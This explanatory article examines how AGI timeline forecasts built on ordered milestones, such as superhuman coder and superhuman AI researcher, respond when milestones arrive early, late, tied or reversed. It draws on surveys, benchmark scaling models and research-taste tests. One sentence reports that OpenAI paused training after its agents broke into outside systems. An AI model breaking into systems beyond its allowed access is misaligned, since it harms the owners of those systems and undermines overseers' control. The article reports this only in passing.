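# How skipped or reordered milestones change AGI timeline forecasts

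## How forecasts use a series of milestones to date AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Many forecasters estimate when it will arrive by first dating milestones, which are lesser capabilities they expect to come first, and then reasoning from those dates to AGI. An ordered series of milestones is called a ladder, and each milestone in it is a rung.

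Milestones can arrive in a different order than a forecast assumes. Suppose a forecaster predicts in 2026 that AI will automate coding in 2028 and the rest of AI research two years later, in 2030. Then in 2027 a company builds a system that matches its best scientists at choosing experiments and learning from the results, a skill called research taste, but engineers still have to repair the code it writes. The forecaster might move the 2030 date earlier, because the hard part may have come three years early, or later, because coding may be harder than anyone thought. The forecaster might also keep 2030 but widen the uncertainty around it, having perhaps understood the subject less well than the precise dates suggested. The original calculation doesn't settle which revision is right, because it adds two years to the date when coding is automated, and that hasn't happened yet.

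The gap is the time between one milestone and the next. Two milestones tie when one system reaches both at once, so the gap is zero. A skip occurs when a later milestone is reached while an earlier one that was supposed to be necessary is still unmet. If the earlier milestone is met afterwards, the skip becomes a reversal, because the two milestones came in the opposite order to the forecast.

### What a forecast states, and why it needs milestones

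A careful forecast spreads probability over many dates. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave fully automated coding a 10% chance of arriving before mid-2027 (his 10th percentile), a 50% chance of arriving before mid-2032 (his median), and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085 (his 90th percentile) or never. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles, called the 80% interval, runs from five years before his median to more than fifty years after it, so quoting only "2032" leaves out most of his forecast. His model gave a median of late 2030, but he chose a later date, largely because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

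Forecasters use milestones instead of asking directly about AGI mostly because people mean different things by the term. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 under one definition of AGI and 2116 under another. The survey also found large differences between respondents who gave a probability for a fixed year and those who gave a year for a fixed probability. Practised forecasters have the same problem with definitions. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opens his discussion of the latest predictions with "Time Until What?", since people who appear to disagree about dates are often predicting different events.

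A nearer milestone can have a sharper definition, and the forecaster can check it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Within about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI agents had improved at coding faster than he expected. Forecasters can't check AGI itself this way, and progress in coding is evidence about AGI only if the link from coding to AGI holds.

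### Extrapolating the pace of past rungs

Forecasters use a series of milestones to date AGI in two ways. One is to measure how fast AI passed the earlier milestones and assume that the pace will continue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did this in 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil, and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler. He argued that another jump of the same size by the end of 2027 could well produce models that outdo people with PhDs and can do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. He used "AGI" to mean that last ability.

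The argument depends less on the school ages than it seems to, because the gaps between them are one year and three years, which don't show a steady pace. Aschenbrenner took his pace from effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training a model multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. He estimated that GPT-4 had 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more effective compute than GPT-2, and he expected 3 to 6 more in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", meaning tools, longer context and better reasoning habits that would turn a chatbot into an agent able to work alone for weeks. The forecast depends mainly on whether equal multiplications of effective compute produce equal steps in ability, including steps that no model has yet taken.

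Aschenbrenner argued that forecasters should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude AGI needs, and should derive their uncertainty about the year from that. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI could take anything up to 15 more, all equally likely. He expected more than 10 this decade, then much slower growth once spending approaches the limits of the economy and the easy gains in chips run out. About two thirds of the probability would then fall within the decade, with the rest spread over a long tail. On this view, if AGI doesn't arrive in that period, the expected delay is more than a year or two. He wrote that if the present build-up doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, it might be a long way out.

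Critics objected to the starting point. Lawfare published a critique that lists the comparison of GPT-4 with a bright high-schooler as the first "leap of faith" in the argument, and Aschenbrenner himself had called such comparisons difficult and flawed. As of late November 2026, his deadline is still a year away, and so far it has held up better than the school-age comparison. Companies now run their research with agents much like the ones he described, but AI's abilities don't match any single school age. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic has since cut the machine-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, it is far beyond what most experts with PhDs ever do. Yet in October, OpenAI's agents, working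 alone, still failed at most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### Chaining one milestone to the next

Which skill comes first hardly matters in an extrapolation like Aschenbrenner's, which depends only on total effective compute. Order matters much more in a chained forecast, where the forecaster names the milestones, dates the first, and adds the estimated gap to date the next. The best-known example is the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, which puts a "superhuman coder" first and a "superhuman AI researcher" after it. OpenAI's five levels also put milestones in order, from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to AI that does the work of a whole organisation, but they don't include dates.

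OpenAI has a shorter series of milestones, with dates. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, as The Information reported. OpenAI treats these as goals, and its public statements don't derive the later date from the earlier one. But the milestones are eighteen months apart, and anyone who takes both dates seriously has to decide what happens to the second if intern-level AI arrives late or without some of the expected skills.

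In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal on time "according to our measurements" and was making strong progress towards the automated researcher. OpenAI defines an intern as AI that does clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months, more than half had needed at least one human intervention. Because the definition sets no success rate, a stricter judge could accept all of OpenAI's figures and still count the eighteen months to the automated researcher from a later date.

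OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

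Success rates by type of work make the opening example look less contrived. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives agents' success rates as 58% for analysis, 43% for building research infrastructure, and only 25% for code for the systems that run finished models. Agents therefore do better at some research work than at some coding. This isn't a reversal of the two milestones, because the tasks may differ in difficulty and analysing a result is a small part of a researcher's job. Humans still lead on the parts that people usually mean by research taste. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some of them described working out ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's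 coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last.

The eighteen-month gap to March 2028 may also grow because people choose to slow development, a possibility forecasters miss if they treat the gap purely as a measure of technical difficulty. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer after its agents broke into outside systems. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, over the same weekend as the September announcement, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

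### Why the automation of AI research matters so much

Both OpenAI and the forecasters care about automated research because AI research produces better AI. If an early milestone lets a company do that research faster, the later milestones come sooner than they would have with human researchers alone. Automating most other jobs, such as accountancy, would do little to speed up AI development.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) measures the effect as a research speed-up, the number of weeks of software progress without AI help that equal one week with it. A forecaster can then estimate how long the work between two milestones would take people alone and divide by the speed-up. A gap of three years for people alone lasts eighteen months with a constant speed-up of two. If the speed-up is two for the first half of the work and four for the second, the halves take nine months and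 four and a half months, for a total of just over a year. An early milestone therefore shows how far AI has come and also shortens the gaps that follow. If it doesn't arrive in its expected place, the later work goes without its speed-up, unless whatever arrived instead supplies one.

Speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole by much less. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous only doubles the pace, since the other half takes as long as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about a hundred times faster, but estimated that research overall would go only five times faster, because experiments take time to run and people have to interpret them. OpenAI similarly expects that the tasks hardest to automate will fill more of its own researchers' time, and that the supply of computing power may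 matter more.

The most detailed outside estimate of the present speed-up comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which reported in November 2026 on an investigation inside Anthropic. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't work on this report, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. However, outsiders can't check the whole case, because the public version leaves out the analysis of bottlenecks, which one would want to see before extrapolating, as Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential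 RSI in 2027* notes.

METR's estimate immediately changed forecasts for later milestones. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now Lifland and colleagues all think one will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, though they warn that they wrote in haste and may have made modelling errors. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat under 50%. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites workplace data from OpenAI and Google that show agents handling far shorter tasks than the forecasts project, and he finds the gap growing every month. He and METR could both be right, since a company can make progress at twice the old rate while its agents still struggle with a day of messy work. But for METR's estimate to lead to a superhuman researcher in 2027, the gap Naam describes would have to close within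 about a year.

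## What makes one milestone come before another

Most forecasters expect AI to automate coding before the rest of AI research, for three separate reasons. Coding is part of a researcher's job, so an AI that can do the whole job can also code. An AI that codes well helps people build one that can do the whole job. And coding may be easier to automate. These reasons are easy to confuse because they all imply the same order, but they fail under different conditions.

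### When one milestone is part of another

One milestone is a component of another if any system that meets the later milestone's definition must also meet the earlier one's. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the AI 2027 milestones this way. Their superhuman coder does the coding tasks in AI research thirty times faster than the company's best coder, and 5% of the company's computing power is enough to run thirty times as many copies as the company has human researchers. Their superhuman AI researcher has the same advantages in speed and numbers, but for the best researcher's whole job. They write that the coder "cannot come after" the researcher, because coding is a subset of AI research.

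Nested milestones can't arrive in reverse order, but they can arrive at the same time. If coding is the last skill AI lacks, the first superhuman coder is also the first superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this a 15% chance, partly because of Moravec's paradox: tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. People are therefore bad at guessing which skill will come last. Kokotajlo and Lifland also thought that a great engineer and a great scientist might differ mainly in what they know, and might plan and notice when they are stuck in the same way.

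Nesting holds only if the later milestone requires an AI to meet the full standard on every part of the job. Suppose the best researcher, who is also the company's best coder, spends 60 hours on a project, half of them coding. An AI that finishes the project in two hours is thirty times faster overall. But it might spend an hour and a half on the coding, making it only twenty times faster at that, and half an hour on everything else, making it sixty times faster there. Read literally, the definitions make this system a superhuman researcher but not a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude this case by stating that the coder can't come second, so the order depends partly on their stipulation and not just on the fact that researchers write code.

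In its later model, the AI Futures Project made the stipulation a formal condition. It defines a superhuman AI researcher mainly by research taste, which must be as good as the company would have if all its human researchers were as skilled as its best one. The system must also qualify as an Automated Coder, meaning the company could remove all its human coders and still progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. Without that condition, the two milestones would measure separate skills, and either could come first.

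The extra condition is easy to leave out of a summary. In November, Lifland and colleagues described the superhuman AI researcher milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A company might make that choice for AI with brilliant taste and mediocre code, while still preferring human engineers for coding. Under this informal description, the researcher milestone could come before the coder milestone.

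Nesting can also fail when someone mixes definitions from two forecasts. The AI Futures Model dropped AI 2027's requirement that a superhuman researcher be thirty times faster and thirty times more numerous. A system could therefore be a superhuman researcher in the newer model but too slow to be a superhuman coder in AI 2027. Someone who took the researcher milestone from the newer model and the coder milestone from AI 2027 would then see the researcher arrive first, which is impossible within either forecast.

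### When one milestone helps to bring about another

Milestones have a causal order if reaching the earlier one helps people reach the later one. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected superhuman coders to help by catching bugs before they ruin an experiment, stopping experiments as soon as the result is clear, and building environments for training the next AI. In one such environment, an AI might have to predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it. In another, an AI trained without any data from the last six months might have to predict the most promising breakthroughs of those months.

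Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people could give AI the missing research skills without help from automated coders, though it would probably take several years. If automated coding is late, work on research taste can continue without it and might finish first.

A stronger causal claim is that AI can learn research taste only from a huge number of experiments, which only automated coders could run. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, found evidence against this for one part of taste. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict which of two research ideas, such as two methods of getting round a chatbot's safety training, would do better on a set of benchmarks. The model trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas from conference papers and could consult earlier research. It chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, while leading models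 without the training did no better than guessing.

The system learned from experiments that people had already run and published, so it didn't need automated coders to run more. Published experiments may not be enough to reach the level of the best scientists, because papers leave out most failed attempts and much of what researchers learn by working together. An AI might have to run its own experiments to learn the rest.

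AI's help in reaching later milestones also grows gradually. METR's estimate of the present speed-up at Anthropic, for instance, is for AI that hasn't yet replaced the company's engineers. A forecaster who starts the speed-up only once coding is fully automated will start it too late. The speed-up also depends on how much useful work AI takes over, and some of that work may not be coding.

### When one milestone is easier than another

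The remaining reason is difficulty. Two milestones may depend on the same general ability, with the later one needing more of it. The earlier milestone is then an indicator, because reaching it is evidence that the ability has grown, even if it is neither part of the later milestone nor a cause of it. Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4 with a bright high-schooler is an example. Writing a good school essay isn't part of AI research and doesn't speed it up, but a model that can write one is probably closer to doing research than one that can't.

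Forecasting models differ in how tightly they tie coding to research taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate the two skills, so neither can overtake the other. The AI Futures Project's model tracks them separately but assumes they're correlated, so in simulations where coding improves quickly, taste tends to improve quickly too. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI has the taste of a median AI company researcher at about the time it speeds up coding tenfold. He thought this "sounds about right".

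Kokotajlo and Lifland's main argument for coding coming first is that there is a great deal of code to learn from and that checking code is easier than checking whether someone chose the right experiment. This argument doesn't depend on there being a single general ability. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton similarly observe that most efforts to automate research concentrate on fields with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software engineering. But training methods can change, and if a company found an inexpensive and accurate way to score research judgement, that skill could catch up with coding or pass it. Wen and colleagues did this for one narrow judgement by using published results as the score, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 52% to 77%.

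Specialised training can also make an indicator misleading. Suppose a company trains an AI so heavily on coding that it can replace the engineers, but its other abilities barely improve. Automated coding would then be weak evidence that research taste is close. The other two reasons for the order would still hold, because automated coding would speed up research and a superhuman researcher would need to be able to code.

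### Research taste without reliable code

The company whose system has superb research taste but writes unreliable code hasn't built a superhuman coder or an Automated Coder. It hasn't built a superhuman researcher either, because AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model both require one to be able to code. Neither the coding milestone nor the research milestone has arrived, so their order is intact. But the forecast gap between them was largely the time needed to give a good coder better research taste, and this system already has that taste.

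C is the date when AI can code well enough, and T is the date when it has all the other research skills, including taste. The coder arrives at C. The researcher arrives at C or T, whichever is later, assuming that one system ends up with both sets of skills. If a forecaster expects C in 2028 and T in 2030, the expected gap between the milestones is two years. If T comes in 2027 and C in 2028, both milestones arrive in 2028 and the gap is zero. If T comes in 2027 but C slips to 2032, the gap is still zero, but the researcher arrives two years later than the 2030 forecast.

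A forecaster could also treat "the best research taste in the world" as a separate milestone. If she thought that AI had to automate coding first, the arrival of that research taste in 2027 is a skip. The skip becomes a reversal when reliable coding follows. The superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher then arrive together, which is a tie. Because the same events are a reversal of the two skills and a tie between the two nested milestones, anyone reporting that "the order broke" needs to name the pair.

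The forecasts already allow for milder versions of this. In the AI Futures Model, a superhuman researcher follows the automation of coding sooner if AI has better research taste at that point. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a typical superhuman coder to have the taste of a researcher at the 25th percentile of the company, so about three quarters of the human researchers would have better judgement. They expected this level to vary, and their forecast of the gap between superhuman coder and superhuman researcher covers many possible levels. The system with superb taste and bad code lies outside that range because it acquires its taste before there is a superhuman coder, which is where the gap starts.

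Such a system might also speed up research while people write the code. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster a company would progress if everyone there were as good as its best people instead of its median ones. The median answer was 6.25 times, and they attributed a factor of 3.25 to better choice of experiments. The actual gain would be smaller, because companies already let some of their best people choose experiments. Even so, an AI that only gave advice might provide a good part of the speed-up that the forecast expected from automated coding.

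### Breaks that are only apparent

Some milestones only appear to occur out of order because a threshold is loosely defined. In *AI Futures Model*, the date of the Automated Coder originally depended on a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it's unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that in April he cut the horizon he required from three years to one. A system with a two-year horizon therefore counts as an Automated Coder under the new threshold but not under the old one. If that system appeared just before some other milestone, whether the Automated Coder came first would depend on which threshold the forecaster used.

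Other apparent breaks in the order come from a test that is easier than the job it stands for. Wen and colleagues also compared their system with people, using 45 pairs of ideas about language models. The AI chose correctly in 29 cases, and the majority vote of five experts in 22. But choosing between two finished ideas is only a small part of a researcher's judgement, since somebody had to find the problem and think of the ideas. The human standard was also low, because the experts did slightly worse than a coin toss. Using only the most accurate expert on each topic raised their score to 27. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI had superhuman research taste in 2025, well before it could replace a company's coders.

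Broader tests from 2026 had different results. Baig and colleagues asked AI models which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would be right about 77% of the time. The remaining models' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

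In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The ideas in the human papers overlapped modestly with one another, and the AI proposals overlapped with them only 18% as much.

These results fit the expected order, in which taste comes after coding. However, both tests measure taste by agreement with human researchers, and an AI with much better taste than theirs might disagree with them. Zhong and colleagues checked for this by having experts review proposals without knowing which came from AI. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst ratings, so they were probably weak ideas rather than neglected good ones.

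In Baig and colleagues' test, the researchers whose preferences set the human standard agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. Agreement rose to 68% when the team kept only confident judgements made after discussion. *TastyBench* instead uses the rate at which papers gain citations, which doesn't require asking experts, and finds that leading models predict it badly. Its developers suspect that citations are a poor measure of taste too. Bad tests can make milestones seem to arrive out of the expected order when they haven't, and they can also hide a real change in the order. If AI did acquire excellent taste before it could code reliably, these tests might miss it.

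Milestones can also seem to arrive out of order when two different systems each reach one of them. Wen and colleagues' system predicts which idea will work, and a company could use it alongside a separate coding agent, but neither can do the other's job. AI 2027 defines its milestones for a single AI system, so the company wouldn't have a superhuman researcher just by owning both. By contrast, several specialised AIs could together meet Kokotajlo and colleagues' condition for an Automated Coder, which is that a company would rather lose its software engineers than its AIs. It would be reasonable to treat connected systems as one if they did the whole research job without people, but the job wouldn't yet be automated if people still had to turn each idea into instructions and sort out the misunderstandings.

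### Testing for a fixed order

In the 1940s, the social scientist Louis Guttman developed a way to test whether a set of tasks has a fixed order. On a Guttman scale, anyone who passes a task also passes every easier one, so you can tell which tasks someone passed from how many they passed. Four tasks allow sixteen patterns of passes and failures, but only five fit a given order. The table applies this test to five invented AI systems, with the tasks in their supposed order of difficulty.

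| System | Writes a short program | Fixes a large program | Runs an experiment that a person designed | Chooses the next experiment well | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0 |
| D | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 |
| E | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |

The number of errors in a row is the fewest results that would have to change for the row to fit the scale. System D, which has good taste and unreliable code, has one error, because its row would fit if it had failed the last task. The coefficient of reproducibility is 1 minus the number of errors divided by the number of responses, so one error in twenty responses gives 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. Under another counting method, a system with two passes should have passed the two easiest tasks, so D has two errors and the coefficient is 0.90.

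Both figures look high, but D is the kind of exception that would make a forecast wrong. The coefficient averages over all the systems and tasks, so it can be high because of many easy cases even when there is an important failure among the harder tasks. Forecasters also cannot use the record to test the order of milestones that no system has reached. No AI has yet qualified as an Automated Coder or a superhuman researcher, so they have to assume that whatever put the easier tasks in order will do the same for the harder ones.

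A good fit also doesn't explain the order. Tasks may form a Guttman scale because the easier ones are components of the harder ones, or because they all need different amounts of one ability. A causal order may not appear in such a table. For example, automated coders could help people build a specialised system that has excellent taste but can't code. The milestones would have arrived in the expected order, but the specialised system would look like D. To test a causal order, a forecaster needs to know when each ability arrived and what helped produce it.

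Real data seldom fit a Guttman scale perfectly, so statisticians also use probabilistic versions, such as the Rasch model. In this model, a more able system is more likely to pass any given task, and every system is less likely to pass a harder one. An occasional exception like D is compatible with a single ability. If many systems showed D's pattern, it would be better to conclude that coding and taste are separate abilities.

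### Milestones with no fixed order

Milestones that represent separate abilities have a partial order, meaning that some pairs have a fixed order and others can come in either order. A superhuman AI researcher can't arrive before AI has both the coding skill and the research taste the job needs, but either of those may come first. If the job needed five skills and none depended on another, the skills could arrive in 120 different orders, and in every one the researcher would arrive with the last skill.

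Kokotajlo and Lifland's main milestones come in a fixed order, but they also consider an AI that matches the median researcher at an AI company, which could arrive before or after the superhuman coder. A superhuman coder might have worse research taste than the median researcher, and an AI equivalent to that researcher needn't code as well as the best engineer, so an AI could reach either milestone without the other. They estimated that the AI matching the median researcher would arrive up to three months before the superhuman coder, assuming the coder's excellent code would partly make up for its below-average taste. If AI's taste lagged further behind its coding, the superhuman coder could come first.

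Research taste may be several abilities with no fixed order. Zhong and colleagues found that AI proposals matched human papers far more often on the problem and motivation than on the method and research plan, even though people often think choosing the problem takes the most taste. Wen and colleagues' system could predict which of two methods would work better without inventing either. A forecaster who treats research taste as a single milestone has to decide which of these abilities an AI needs to reach it.

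## How well predicted orders have held

A forecaster can get every date wrong and still get the order right. To test a predicted order, you compare milestones two at a time and check whether the one expected first came first. Surveys of AI researchers provide the longest record for this test, because their oldest forecasts are now ten years old.

### Eight tasks from 2016

AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. The first three surveys used nearly the same questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would manage each of 32 tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that they gave AI at least an even chance of managing 20 of the tasks within ten years, a period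 that ended in mid-2026.

As Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), a respondent gives three year-probability pairs for a task. Analysts fit a curve to each respondent's answers and then combine the curves. The forecast date is where the combined curve reaches 50%. Each respondent dated only a few of the 32 tasks, so the forecast order comes from comparing averages across partly different groups of people.

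The table lists eight of the tasks in the order that the 2016 survey implied.

| Task | Years until a 50% chance, from mid-2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 | 2019: the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 5.6 | Not clearly reached |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech as well as a typical person | 7.8 | 2022: OpenAI's Whisper came close to professional transcribers |
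| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 | 2021: OpenAI's first Codex model |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 9.6 | 2023: GPT-4 earned the top grade on a US high-school history exam |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 33.0 | Not clearly reached |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 33.8 | 2025: a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on a paper where the best human got 90 |
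| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 43.4 | 2026: an OpenAI model solved a famous geometry problem |

Six of these tasks have an arrival year, and fourteen of the fifteen pairs they form came in the expected order. In the remaining pair, researchers expected transcription about five months before simple Python code, but it arrived about a year after. This result depends on what counts as arrival, because Microsoft claimed in October 2016 that its software transcribed phone calls as well as people do. If that counts, transcription came before Python, as forecast, but also before poker, which researchers had expected to come before transcription.

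The predicted order looks less accurate when the two unachieved tasks are included. Researchers expected AI to do laundry by about 2022, and robots could fold clothes by 2025, but slowly. If that doesn't count as achieving the task, AI has already achieved five tasks that were expected after laundry, and those five pairs will be reversed whenever laundry is achieved. The bestseller adds two more reversals, because researchers expected it before both mathematics tasks, which brings the total to eight in 27 pairs. The 28th pair, laundry and the bestseller, has no result yet because neither task is done. Counting only achieved tasks therefore makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, since the missing tasks are often the ones that broke the order.

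The last row of the table is open to dispute. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes how the model solved a problem about distances between points in a plane, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and how nine mathematicians checked the proof and then wrote a paper on it. But the survey question was about AI that routinely proves such theorems and also decides what to prove, and one proof doesn't meet that standard. If this task is still open too, there are six reversals in 25 pairs, and three pairs have no result.

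Eight hand-picked tasks can't establish an error rate, and many of the pairs were easy to order because their forecasts were decades apart. But five of the eight reversals involve laundry, the only physical task. Researchers did much better at ordering tasks that consist of text and symbols. Coding and research taste are both such tasks, so this mildly supports the forecast that coding will come before research taste.

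The milestone pairs that occurred in the predicted order are a bigger problem for chained forecasts. Researchers expected 24 years between the history essay and the Putnam, but the actual gap was under three. A forecaster who added the expected gap to the essay milestone's 2023 date would have predicted the Putnam result for 2047, despite having the order right.

Later surveys mostly changed the predicted dates of milestones, which can leave their order unchanged. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, some of whom had also answered in 2016. The 2019 group expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

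The 2023 survey also contains an order that makes little sense. Its later date for AGI, 2116, is for machines being able to take over every occupation (Grace, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). An occupation consists of tasks, so that date should be close to the date for machines being able to do every task, but it is 69 years later. Forecasters may date milestones as if they were unrelated, even when one very nearly includes the other.

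### One ability behind many tests

An order is more likely to hold if a single ability lies behind all the tasks. Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers run on their models, allow a much larger check of this than eight tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on one scale, using a close relative of the Rasch model, the probabilistic version of a Guttman scale. They predict a model's score on a benchmark as

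score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit better scores 88% and a model one unit worse scores 12%.

Ho and Denain's team fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model and a benchmark can share the scale even if nobody has tested that model on that benchmark, because scores from other models link them. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, but the estimated ability of the best models still rises fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year. So if two benchmarks have the same slope and one is 0.55 units harder, models should reach a given score on it roughly a year later.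 The research institute Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it scales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The fit is good but still allows reversals in the predicted order. The single ability accounts for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the remaining variation follows a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. As Ho and colleagues point out, this is weak evidence that the companies train for different things.

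Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the remainder with principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component gives positive weight to every benchmark listed and captures about half the variance. The second, which is only borderline significant, separates models that are good at working as agents from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models. The five that score lowest are all OpenAI's.

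The large first component could reflect either a single underlying ability that improves performance on everything, or separate abilities that developers pay to improve together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But under the second explanation, the order of milestones reflects what companies have chosen to pay for, so a company could change it by putting its money into research judgement instead of coding. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

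Much of the general factor's size may also come from comparing models released years apart. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 across categories. But a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so a sample that spans many years produces high correlations even if models of the same age have quite different strengths. Earlier studies also disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors in language models' abilities with another from the same year that found one.

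Even with a perfect fit and only one ability, the order in which a model passes tests can depend on the pass mark. Suppose test A has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, and test B has a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 4. A steadily improving model reaches 50% on A first, at an ability of 1. But it reaches 90% on B first, at an ability of about 2, and on A at about 3.2.

The scale is also least reliable at the top, where forecasters need it most. Few models have done well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these are. At 0.55 units a year, a difference in difficulty of 0.1 corresponds to only about two months, so specialisation can easily determine which of these benchmarks models solve first.

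### Engineering before research

Benchmarks mostly measure tasks with a known answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work closer to a researcher's job. They gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model that works with tables. The agent had six days on each question, with $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

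The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers, with human help on logistics such as credentials and one software bug. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

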